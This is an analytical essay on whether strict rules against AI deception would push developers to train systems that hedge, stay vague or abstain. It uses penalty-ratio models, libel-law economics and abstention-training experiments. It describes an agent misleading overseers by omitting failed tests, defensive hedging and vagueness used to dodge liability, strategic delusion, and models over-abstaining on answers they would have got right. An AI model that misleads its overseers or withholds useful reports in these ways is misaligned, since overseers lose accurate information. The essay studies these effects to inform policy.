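# Hedging, refusal and vagueness as effects of strict rules against AI deception

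## What would a strict rule against AI deception forbid?

Scientists, campaigners and policy organisations have proposed rules that would forbid AI systems to deceive the people who supervise them. Most of these proposals target systems that mislead deliberately or habitually. A strict rule would count any false or belief-distorting output as a breach, regardless of intent, care or reasonableness. The worry is that such a rule would over-deter, suppressing useful conduct along with the harmful conduct it targets. A developer who is penalised for every wrong statement, and gains little from a right one, has a reason to train systems that claim less.

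That would hurt overseers most. An overseer is a person or body that relies on an AI system's reports to supervise it: a developer's staff, an outside evaluator or a regulator. A report is any statement the system makes to an overseer about its work, its findings or itself, such as "all tests pass" or "I did not touch the payment server". Overseers depend on such statements more as AI systems take on more of the work. Experts at a closed session in London in December 2025 noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). Public overseers are often poorly placed to check what they are told. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts nine dedicated AI regulators and finds that five, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute,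 have no enforcement powers. Such a body presumably has to rely on what developers show it and what systems report under test.

### Two versions of the rule

A strict rule is purely behavioural, so an adjudicator examines an output and its effects but not why the system produced it. Judging the output and judging its effects can lead to different verdicts, so these are two separate rules.

A rule of "no false statement" forbids any untrue assertion. A rule of "no output that distorts belief" forbids anything that leaves its reader with a less accurate belief than before, even if every sentence in it is true. Each rule forbids some outputs that the other allows. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out a chain of tasks on its own) runs twenty tests on a piece of software, sees eighteen fail, and reports only that the login and payment tests passed. The report contains nothing false,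 but an overseer who concludes from it that the software is healthy now has a less accurate belief, so it breaks only the second rule. If the agent claims to have finished at noon when the overseer watched it finish at one, it breaks only the first rule, because the statement is false but doesn't change what the overseer believes.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew a similar distinction between narrow and broad truthfulness. Narrow truthfulness means avoiding falsehoods. An evaluator disregards why the system made a statement and how any particular listener reacts to it, and the system almost always keeps the option of staying silent. In its strongest form the requirement fits in one line of logic:

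∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S))

Narrow truthfulness requires that every statement a system makes be true. Broad truthfulness also requires the system to avoid misleading people with true statements, to be clear and informative, and to be open about the limits of its knowledge. Evans and colleagues want systems to be broadly truthful but consider this too vague to base precise standards on.

### How close the actual proposals come

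None of the proposals so far is a strict rule, though some come closer than others. The closest is a "red line", a limit that no system may cross, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading computer scientists from China and the West. Participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in Beijing in March 2024. Its clause on deception covers any system "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the statement's other red lines. Those concern self-replication and self-improvement without human approval, undue power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattacks that do serious damage.

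That wording doesn't mention intent, and a system could cross the line using only true sentences, so it resembles the belief-distorting version. It is broader than a strict rule in one respect, because the mere ability to mislead is enough to cross the line. But the word "consistently" excludes isolated errors, and the subject matter is narrow, so an agent that misreports a failed software test does not come close to crossing it. The statement also puts the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the line. That burden could lead to some of the same caution, because developers can more easily show that a system does not mislead if it rarely makes definite claims.

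Later in 2024 the group met in Venice and asked developers to give domestic authorities such a demonstration. The version in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the Beijing clause as a ban on systems that can "deceive their creators". This omits the word "consistently" and the restriction on subject matter, so a law based on it could be much stricter than what the scientists signed. Later statements have not made the clause more precise. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 warned that future systems may deceive humans and called for verifiable behavioural red lines, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports. The 2026 London declaration dealt mainly with cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

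Other red-line efforts are even less strict about deception. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, mentions deceptive behaviour that advanced systems have already shown, and asks governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The experts at the December session in London named lying and scheming in pursuit of hidden objectives as an unacceptable risk. But the red lines they discussed under that heading, as The Future Society records them, would ban self-modification, access to money and computing infrastructure, and covert collusion between systems, not false statements as such. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyber offence and large-scale manipulation, and sets "yellow lines" below them as early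 warnings. Under such a framework, one false report would be at most a piece of evidence.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) lists nine example red lines, which include impersonating a human and defaming real people but not misleading an overseer. The one on discrimination applies "whether intentional or inadvertent", so not every line requires intent.

Researchers' definitions of AI deception also tend to set mental states aside, but each keeps a condition that a strict rule would drop. A well-known definition by Park and colleagues, restated in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), requires that the system induce false beliefs systematically and in pursuit of something other than the truth. *AI Deception* (2025) requires that the false belief end up benefiting the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) comes closest to the belief-distorting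 version, since it covers technically true but misleading outputs and strategic omissions, but it excludes bugs, errors and hallucinations (fluent inventions with no basis in fact). A strict rule would treat a hallucinated test result as the same breach as a calculated lie about that test.

### The case for strictness

The exemption for honest error might be removed mostly because it is so hard to establish that an error was honest. A court can question a human witness, read her letters and infer what she knew. With a language model, the same false sentence can have quite different causes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* contrasts a model that repeats a misconception because its training made the false continuation likely with a model that favours the falsehood for its misleading effect. Evans and colleagues think it very difficult to evaluate the honesty of an arbitrary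 system, and they point out that a developer who wanted to get away with lies could build one so opaque that the word "belief" hardly applied to it. Honesty is even harder to establish in systems with many parts. A company's spokeswoman may sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be untrue. A network of AI components could do the same, and an investigator would find a false report but no component that disbelieved it.

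Allowing excuses would also change what developers build. If sincerity is a defence, training can favour systems that believe whatever is convenient to say, a failure that Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. This could arise by accident, when training rewards both honesty and certain false statements, or a developer could induce it deliberately. Under a strict rule, sincerity would be no defence. Nor could the developer of a deceptive system excuse its false statements as hallucinations, which the developer would otherwise have a strong incentive to do.

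A rule that forbids only false statements is also easier to apply than one that forbids distorting a reader's beliefs. The World Economic Forum publication says a prohibited behaviour should be well-defined and measurable, and "the agent reported a pass and the log shows a failure" clearly meets that test. To decide whether a belief was distorted, an adjudicator has to establish what the reader thought before and after, and what caused the change. Participants in the London session similarly found it hard to define "material" manipulation and to prove that a system had caused a particular psychological harm.

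I would be easy to overrate what these arguments establish.

These arguments are good reasons not to ask about intent, but weaker reasons for liability without fault. Evans and colleagues, who make most of them, would penalise only negligent falsehoods, those that a contemporary system should have recognised as too likely to be false. They think it unfair to penalise a false claim that all the available information supported. A bright-line rule is also of little use when nobody can detect breaches, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* concludes that authorities are least likely to detect breaches of absolute prohibitions.

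### One incident, four reports

A developer under a strict rule can train a system towards three kinds of evasion. A defensive hedge is a qualifier that avoids blame but does not reflect how uncertain the speaker is. A vague statement fits several states of the world when the speaker could have named one. Abstention is giving no answer, by refusing or claiming not to know. All three can look like modesty, so they are easy to confuse with calibrated uncertainty, in which stated confidence matches how often such statements prove true.

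In an invented incident, an AI agent looks after a company's customer database, and 3,000 records disappear overnight. The agent's evidence makes it 80% likely that its own clean-up script deleted them and 20% likely that a scheduled backup job did. Before reading anything, the overseer thinks the two causes are equally likely.

| Response | Wording of the report | "No false statement" | "No output that distorts belief" |
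|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | "My clean-up script probably deleted the 3,000 records (about 80% likely). The other candidate is the 02:10 backup job. The server log would settle it." | Open to challenge if the backup job did it | Breach if the backup job did it |
| Defensive hedge | "My script may have played some part, but many factors affect data integrity, and this analysis may contain errors." | Satisfied | Satisfied, unless the caveats lead the reader away from the true cause |
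| Vagueness | "Some records became unavailable during overnight processing." | Satisfied | Satisfied, unless the reader infers a temporary fault |
| Abstention | "No comment on the cause." | Satisfied | Satisfied, unless the reader takes silence as reassurance |

The calibrated report is the only useful one, but it is also the most likely to break the rule. Over a hundred such incidents, a perfectly calibrated system would point to the wrong cause about twenty times. Each time, it would raise the overseer's confidence in something untrue from 50% to 80%, which breaches the belief-distorting version of the rule. Yet on average the reports make the overseer's beliefs more accurate. The overseer's Brier score, the mean squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, falls from 0.25 without the report to 0.16 with it. A strict rule applies to each output separately, so the twenty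 misleading reports would still be breaches despite the average improvement.

Under the version that forbids false statements, an adjudicator could still dispute a figure such as "about 80% likely", even though one outcome cannot refute it. Even under their milder standard, Evans and colleagues accept that evaluators could judge a confidently stated probability negligently false for being too high or too low, and they note that expressing less confidence always makes that verdict less likely. They foresaw that AI systems might come to surround every statement with caveats, much as companies do with terms of service for their products, and expected irritated users to push developers to use fewer. Overseers who read incident reports may not apply the same pressure, and regulators usually cannot switch to another provider.

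Abstaining by saying "I don't know" has a further advantage. This is a claim about the system itself, and without reliable tools for inspecting a model's internals, evaluators can test it only against indirect evidence. An agent that is 80% confident in a cause could often say "I don't know" with little risk.

The belief-distorting version could catch the hedge, the vague sentence and the refusal if adjudicators compared the overseer's belief with what it would have been had the agent passed on all the information it had. All three would then break the rule, because each leaves the overseer near 50% when the evidence supported 80%. But this turns the rule into a duty to disclose, and to enforce it somebody has to establish what the agent had worked out and withheld, which is an inquiry that a strict rule was supposed to spare adjudicators.

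The version that forbids false statements has no such baseline to adjust. Writers for the World Economic Forum wanted red lines to demand far more of developers than simple output filters, but a filter that removed every definite claim from a system's reports would fully satisfy this one. Evans and colleagues recognised that a system that makes no statements trivially meets their own formula. They therefore proposed raising both the probability that what a system states is true and the probability that it states a truth when asked for one. They compare these two goals to soundness and completeness in logic. A rule against false statements penalises only failures of soundness, so it does not penalise a system for staying silent.

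## Why would a developer choose silence over a probably true claim?

Silence becomes attractive once a false answer costs the developer much more than a true one earns. The penalty ratio, λ, captures this: it is the cost of a false answer divided by the gain from a true one. Score a true answer as +1, a false one as −λ and an abstention as 0. A system that has probability p of being right then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, and nothing by staying silent. So answering pays only if

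p > λ / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. At λ = 4 it needs to be more than 80% sure, and at λ = 19 more than 95%. The agent in the database incident was 80% sure that its own script had deleted the records, so its developer gains nothing by letting it name the script once λ reaches 4.

This reasoning is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The system should reject whenever its confidence in the best available label falls below a threshold set by the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. Developers can train a language model to follow the same rule by using the three scores as rewards, as Mohamadi, Wang and Li did in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). At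 λ = 20, their model stopped answering logic puzzles altogether.

Most current tests of language models encourage guessing instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This amounts to λ = 0, so a guess never scores lower than silence, and a model that bluffs will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Some penalty on falsehood would therefore improve many systems, but it is difficult to decide how large the penalty should be.

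### A thousand reports

Suppose a system has 1,000 reports to make. It is 99% sure of 600 of them, 90% sure of 300 and 60% sure of the remaining 100, and these confidence levels are accurate. A true report gives the overseer 1 unit of benefit, and a false one does 4 units of harm.

| λ | Confidence needed | Reports answered | Expected true | Expected false | Net value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
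| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 924 | 76 | 620 |
| 4 | 80% | 900 | 864 | 36 | 720 |
| 19 | 95% | 600 | 594 | 6 | 570 |
| 199 | 99.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the system makes its hundred 60% claims, which produce 60 truths and 40 falsehoods and leave the overseer 100 worse off. At λ = 19, it also withholds the three hundred 90% claims, which would have been worth 150 to the overseer. At λ = 199, its coverage, the share of questions that receive a definite answer, drops to zero, and anyone counting only falsehoods would rank this row of the table best.

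The overseer does best at λ = 4 because the penalty for a falsehood then equals the harm it does, h. The overseer benefits from a report when p, the probability that it is true, is above h/(1 + h). The developer reports when p is above λ/(1 + λ), so the two thresholds match when λ = h. If the penalty is lower, the developer makes some reports that do more harm than good, and if it is higher, the developer withholds some that the overseer would want.

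The penalty doesn't have to be exact, since any λ between 1.5 and 9 would make the system withhold the 60% claims and keep the rest. But the overseer would be better off with no penalty than with λ = 19, because without one the system would answer everything, for a value of 620. That ranking depends on the mix of reports, and it would reverse for a system that mostly made 60% guesses. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties that reflect real-world harm ideal but impractical. The harm varies widely from claim to claim, and a false "all tests pass" hurts an overseer far more than a wrong timestamp.

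The example also assumes that the system can accurately estimate its own reliability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Language models seem to have a usable but imperfect measure of their own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, abstains more as its confidence falls and as the threshold in its instructions rises, but gives its confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should.

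Overconfidence can make a harsher penalty look sensible. Suppose the 300 reports that the system rates at 90% are really true only 70% of the time. Each one then has an average value of −0.5 to the overseer, and the total value at λ = 4 falls from 720 to 420. At λ = 19 the system withholds these reports, so the total stays at 570. This is a fair reason to be somewhat stricter with a badly calibrated system, but fixing the calibration would help more, since the system could then tell which claims to keep.

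### When silence costs the overseer something

So far an unanswered question has cost the overseer nothing, which is realistic only if the overseer can easily find the answer elsewhere. In the database incident, silence means that engineers spend hours reading logs, and the script may run again the next night. If each abstention costs the overseer s, an answer is worth having whenever

p > (h − s) / (1 + h)

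With h = 4 and s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%, so the overseer wants even the 60% claims. The values in the table become 620, 570, −30 and −1,500. If silence is as bad as a falsehood, the overseer wants an answer to every question, however unsure the system is. Warnings can come close to this case. For example, a weak suspicion that an intruder has copied a model's weights is worth reporting, because a false alarm wastes an afternoon while a missed theft can't be undone.

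A lawmaker who could fine only falsehoods would have to lower the penalty to account for the harm silence causes. The right ratio becomes (h − s)/(1 + s), which is 1 in the example. A lawmaker who could also fine silence would keep the falsehood penalty at 4 and add a penalty of 1.5 for each abstention. A rule that penalizes only false statements gives the developer no reason to care about the hours that engineers spend on the logs.

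### Why a strict rule tends to overshoot

A strict rule can carry a fine of any size, so a lawmaker could in principle set the fine equal to the harm. Even then, the developer would probably face a λ above h, because the ratio also depends on what the developer gains from a true report, and most of the benefit of a true report goes to the overseer and the public.

Economists have studied the same mismatch in libel law. A newspaper that exposes a corrupt official earns something from its readers, but rivals can repeat the story, and the public benefits when other officials behave better for fear of exposure. Bar-Gill and Hamdani (2002) explain in *Optimal Liability for Libel* that a publisher will publish too little if it collects only part of the benefit of true stories but pays for the full harm of false ones. The US Supreme Court had a similar worry in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964),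 when it protected false statements about public figures unless the speaker knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

Suppose a developer gains 0.2 from a true report that is worth 1 to the overseer. A fine equal to the full harm of 4 is then 20 times the developer's gain (λ = 20), so the system has to be more than 95% sure before it answers, and it withholds reports it is only 90% sure of. Some true reports leave the developer worse off. "My clean-up script deleted the records" helps the overseer but embarrasses the company that built the agent. In such cases, the developer does better if the system stays silent even when it is certain, whatever the fine on falsehoods.

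The usual economic case for strict liability assumes that whoever causes the harm also keeps the benefit. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, imagines an AI creator who earns $2,500 from a first algorithm and $1,000 from a second. Each needs $100 of precautions and still causes $2,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the creator launches only the first algorithm, which is the efficient result. Under a negligence rule, a careful creator is not liable, so it launches both. But if the creator collected only $1,500 of the first algorithm's $2,500 benefit, it would launch neither under strict liability.

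A smaller fine would bring back the missing reports but weaken the developer's reason to check them. Bar-Gill and Hamdani give the example of a newspaper that would earn $50,000 by running a story about a politician, based on a tip that is 70% likely to be true. If damages for a false story are below about $116,000, the newspaper publishes without checking. Between about $116,000 and $238,000, it pays an investigator $10,000, and between about $238,000 and $357,000, it pays for a more thorough $20,000 investigation. Above about $357,000, it drops the story without investigating.

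Their general result is that no single level of damages produces both the right amount of checking and the right decision to publish. Where checking is worth its cost, they would set damages equal to the public benefit of a true story, regardless of the harm from a false one. This differs from the rule that the penalty should equal the harm, which held for the thousand reports because their accuracy was fixed and the developer received the full value of each true one.

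The developer who gains only 0.2 from a true report faces the newspaper's problem. A fine of 0.8 would bring λ back to 4. Suppose a further check would raise one of the 90% reports to 99%. The overseer would gain 0.45 from the check, because in nine cases out of a hundred it replaces a falsehood, a loss of 4, with a truth worth 1. The developer would gain only 0.09, so it would skip any check that cost more than that. A larger fine would increase the developer's gain from the check, but only up to a maximum of 0.18, at a fine of 1.8. Above that fine, the developer prefers silence to an unchecked report.

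The number of statements a system makes can also raise the effective penalty. A system that is right 99.9% of the time will make about 1,000 false statements in a million. If the developer paid a fixed fine for each, volume alone would not move the threshold, because the gains would grow in step with the fines. But under an absolute prohibition, a single breach might force the developer to withdraw the system, in which case it would care mainly about its chance of having no breaches at all. To have a 95% chance of making a million statements without a falsehood, the system would need an error rate of about one in 20 million. A developer is unlikely to reach that by making the system more accurate, but it can make the system say much less. The developer might also conclude that a breach is inevitable and stop trying to prevent them, since breaches after the first would carry no extra penalty.

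However, a fine far above the harm is not always excessive. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that damages should ordinarily exceed compensation only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If an overseer catches one falsehood in five, a fine of 20 for a harm of 4 gives the right expected penalty, 4. Craswell (1999) finds in *Deterrence and Damages* that under some penalty regimes the best fine is lower than this calculation gives.

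The calculation also works badly when some claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone with the log can refute "the payment tests passed at 14:05", but hardly anyone can refute "the system appears broadly stable". A uniform fine of 20 then produces a λ near 20 for the precise claim and near zero for the vague one. A developer can avoid most of the expected penalty by making its system's claims vaguer, even if the system makes just as many claims and is no more accurate.

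### Uncertain standards can deter too much or too little

A developer may also be unsure how an adjudicator will apply the rule. The theory of how such uncertainty affects behaviour comes from Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, and their working paper of the previous year, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the mathematics. A firm chooses how much risk to impose on others, without knowing exactly where a court will draw the line. If the court finds against the firm, it pays for all the harm it has caused. Whether the firm takes too much or too little risk depends on the sign of

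[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

Here x\* is the best level of risk for society, L(x) is the expected harm at risk level x, and F(x) is the probability that the firm has to pay. L′ and F′ are the rates at which these rise with risk. The left-hand term reflects the firm's chance of escaping liability, which makes it careless. The right-hand term reflects an extra reward for caution, because taking less risk also makes the firm less likely to pay at all. If the total is negative, the firm is too cautious.

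The rate of false reports in the table can serve as a measure of risk. At λ = 4, 36 of the 900 answers were false, a rate of 4%. Suppose this is the best rate, so that cutting it by one percentage point would spare the overseer 1 unit of harm but lose useful reports worth about as much. The developer thinks the adjudicator's tolerance is equally likely to be anywhere between 2% and 6%. At 4%, the developer has a 50% chance of paying for 4 units of harm, an expected cost of 2. At 3%, it has a 25% chance of paying for 3 units, an expected cost of 0.75. The cut saves the developer 1.25 but spares the overseer only 1, so the developer reduces false reports below the best rate, even though the adjudicator is as likely to be too lenient as too harsh.

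Other assumptions lead to too little deterrence:

- If adjudicators pursue a quarter of developers at random, whatever their false-report rates, the same cut saves the developer only 0.25. Caution no longer improves its chance of escape.
- If the developer pays only for the harm above the tolerated rate, the cut saves it about 0.38. Calfee and Craswell prove that this way of setting damages can never produce over-compliance when the standard is uncertain.
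- If the best level of care removes nearly all the risk, L(x\*) is tiny and the extra reward for caution shrinks with it. Reports copied straight from a test log are probably like this, so over-deterrence is less of a worry there.

Risk aversion has the opposite effect, making over-compliance more likely when the firm pays for the full harm. *Probabilistic Compliance* describes the overall relationship between legal uncertainty and deterrence as still ambiguous in theory, but argues that less uncertainty tends to make firms take more compliant positions.

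How much of this applies to a strict rule depends on the version of the rule. If adjudicators caught every false statement and charged the developer for exactly the harm each one caused, F would equal 1 at every level of risk and both terms in the formula would vanish. A rule against false statements could come fairly close to this when a statement can be checked conclusively against a log. "Belief-distorting" is a much vaguer standard, and a developer can often move further from the disputed boundary with little loss to itself. Sarel notes that firms which fear mistakes by courts may over-invest in precautions to make their care obvious. A developer writing a report can do this most easily by adding caveats.

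### Penalties for omission

If the belief-distorting version is read as a duty to disclose, it also penalises omissions, such as the eighteen failed tests that the agent left out of its report. But an omission penalty can also be too large. If the developer receives a penalty of μ for each abstention, the answering threshold becomes (λ − μ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 19, a μ of 9 lowers the threshold from 95% to 50%. A μ of 19 lowers it to zero, and the developer then does best if the system answers every question, including those on which it can only guess.

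The same pressure affects how much a developer puts in a report. Suppose leaving out a fact that later matters costs the overseer 4, and the developer is fined the same amount. Including a fact costs the developer 0.01 in computing and storage, so it is in the developer's interest to include anything with more than a 1 in 400 chance of mattering. But if each fact also costs the overseer 0.1 to read, a fact is worth including overall only if its chance of mattering is roughly 1 in 40 or better. An agent might have 10,000 log entries, each with a 1 in 200 chance of mattering. Reading them all would cost the overseer 1,000 and prevent 200 of harm, yet the developer would still send every one. Banks reacted in much the same way when they faced heavier penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions.

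If the fine for an omission equals the harm it causes, reports become too long, because the overseer, not the developer, spends the time reading them. Setting the fine for false statements the same way leads the developer to withhold claims that are probably true, because the overseer gets the benefit when they are right. A rule could correct either problem with a smaller fine, but a smaller fine for omissions shortens reports, while a smaller fine for falsehoods leads the developer to disclose more.

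A developer that faces heavy penalties for both can easily avoid them by having the system mention every possibility without asserting any. In the database incident, the report might list the clean-up script, the backup job, a disk fault and a dozen other possible causes, and add that the agent cannot exclude any of them. Every sentence would be true, and the list would include the actual cause. To find a breach, an adjudicator would have to show that the agent had ranked the causes and left the ranking out of the report.

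## What do language models do when false answers are penalised more heavily?

Most language models have learned under incentives that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers compare such a model to a student who bluffs in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

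Some of these errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. But in a summary published by OpenAI, where three of the four researchers work, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when it hasn't learned a fact.

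Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few specialised hallucination tests will change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose changing those benchmarks and stating the penalty along with the question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) quote the proposed instruction in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Under this instruction, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With t at 80%, a mistake loses 4 points, so this is the penalty ratio λ in another form. Kalai and colleagues published a later version of their argument in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

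### When the penalty appears only in the prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether leading models respond to such an instruction. They gave eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,319 school maths problems, 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams and 448 graduate-level science questions. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, or no penalty.

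No model abstained on any medical question under any of the five conditions, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 25 points, a model with a 6% error rate earns 94 points per hundred questions but loses 150, so even the most accurate model would have scored higher by always abstaining. Abstention rates also stayed close to zero on the maths problems. In one transcript, DeepSeek-V3 identified a question about salaries as ambiguous and drafted "I don't know" as the safest response, but then gave a wrong answer.

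Some models did respond to the penalty on the science questions, which were harder. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100. That is still far too few abstentions. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, and no model got more than about three-quarters of these questions right. The eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

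A plain request to abstain can have a much larger effect than an announced penalty. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions about obscure facts. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of questions answered fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were false dropped from 53% to 22%. But when the researchers demanded a best guess after each abstention, they found that the model had also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

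They also varied the announced points. At first, GPT-5 mini got 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and it withheld 48% of its wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed that share, which was then 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased it to 78%, but the share of correct answers that the model still gave fell from 90% to 68%. A model that maximised its expected score would have abstained on almost every question in both cases. With a penalty of 100, answering has the higher expected score only above about 99.4% confidence, and with a reward of 40 for abstaining it never does.

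Writing a large fine for false answers into a prompt has little effect by itself. A legal fine would instead fall on the developer, who could either rewrite the instructions or retrain the model. Rewriting the instructions is easy and can make the model decline many questions, but it gives the developer little control over which answers the model withholds.

### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. They used the three scores from the penalty-ratio calculation as rewards.

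The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle has five to seven characters, who are either knights who always tell the truth or knaves who always lie, and the model has to work out from their statements who is which. The researchers used 80,000 puzzles for training and 10,000 for testing, about a third of them hard. They trained a separate copy of the model at each of six penalties and kept the other settings nearly identical.

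- With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong.
- With λ = 1, 2 or 5, Mohamadi and colleagues report that errors fell below 2%. The models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.
- With λ = 10, errors fell below 1%, and the model abstained on about a third of all puzzles.
- With λ = 20, the model abstained on everything.

The 2% error rate looks slightly low. At λ = 1, the model solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves 3% for errors. Still, a moderate penalty removed most of the errors, and the model abstained mainly on puzzles it found difficult.

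The model trained at λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle, which was too cautious even under its own scoring rule. With a penalty of 20, answering is worthwhile whenever the model is more than about 95% sure. The model trained at λ = 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. When the researchers rescored it with a penalty of 20, it still earned 0.56 points per puzzle, compared with zero for abstaining on every puzzle.

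The training process probably explains this. It compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so if every attempt is "I don't know", they all score zero and leave nothing to reinforce. The model then can't learn that some answers would have scored above zero. The run at λ = 10 nearly got stuck this way. About a quarter of the way through, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, though this later fell to 10%. A developer who trains under a severe penalty could therefore end up with a model that abstains much more than the penalty justifies, and wouldn't notice by counting false answers.

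### Three correct answers for each error avoided

Logic puzzles are artificial, so Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested each version sixteen times on each of 2,538 problems. The first three columns of results below are theirs. The fourth compares each version with the one trained at λ = 0. The last two show the total per hundred questions, using the values from the earlier example, in which a true answer gives the overseer 1 unit of benefit and a false one does 4 units of harm.

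| λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct answers lost per error avoided | Net value if silence is free | Net value if silence costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | – | 43 | 43 |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 0.2 | 63 | 53 |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 0.5 | 62 | 49 |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 1.1 | 61 | 41 |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 2.9 | 52 | 0 |

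With the mildest penalty, the model avoided nearly half of its errors and lost less than one correct answer in a hundred. At λ = 10, it avoided 8.7 errors per hundred questions but lost 25.6 correct answers, or about three for each error avoided. Most of that loss came from the step between λ = 5 and λ = 10, which avoided another 2.5 errors but lost another 19 correct answers, or between seven and eight for each error avoided.

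Compared with no penalty, λ = 10 is worthwhile only if a false answer does at least three times as much harm as a true one does good. At a ratio of 4, it is better than no penalty, but every milder penalty in the table does better still. If each abstention also harms the overseer 1.5 times as much as a true answer helps, as in the database incident where engineers had to read the logs themselves, the most cautious model is worth almost nothing, and even λ = 5 is slightly worse than no penalty.

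At λ = 1, the model mostly abstained on 154 problems, and the version trained without a penalty got only 34% of its attempts at them right. At λ = 10, the model mostly abstained on 878 problems, and the unpenalised version got 75% of its attempts right. The penalty therefore suppressed mostly mistakes when it was mild and mostly correct answers when it was harsh. Abstaining was still consistent with the scoring rule, since at λ = 10 a 75% chance of being right is too low to justify an answer.

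The automatic grader required an exact match, so it penalised some correct answers. Depending on the penalty, between 10% and 21% of the answers it marked wrong differed from the reference solution only in notation. A developer under a strict rule against deception would have to allow for similar mistakes by whoever judged the system's statements, which is one more reason to have the system say less.

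Researchers can recover the missing answers in a laboratory. Mohamadi and colleagues took each question that the most cautious model had declined and passed it to progressively less cautious models. The share of correct answers returned to 90%, but the share of wrong answers rose to 10%. A developer that faces heavy fines for falsehoods has little reason to keep those less cautious models available to an overseer.

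### Silence comes sooner where the model knows less

In a third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on multiple-choice medical questions. Without a penalty, it got half of them right. At λ = 1, it answered 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. At λ = 2, it answered 21% and got 76% right, and at λ = 5, it answered 7% and got 87% right. At λ = 10, it abstained on 99.6% of the questions. Answering at that penalty is worthwhile only with a 91% chance of being right, and none of the medical models was that accurate even on the questions it chose to answer.

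The same penalty reduced the maths model's coverage by a third and stopped the medical model from answering. If a law set one penalty ratio for all reports, systems would stop answering first in the areas where their knowledge was weakest. Those areas probably include new and unusual incidents, where an overseer's best available lead may be a claim that is 75% likely to be true.

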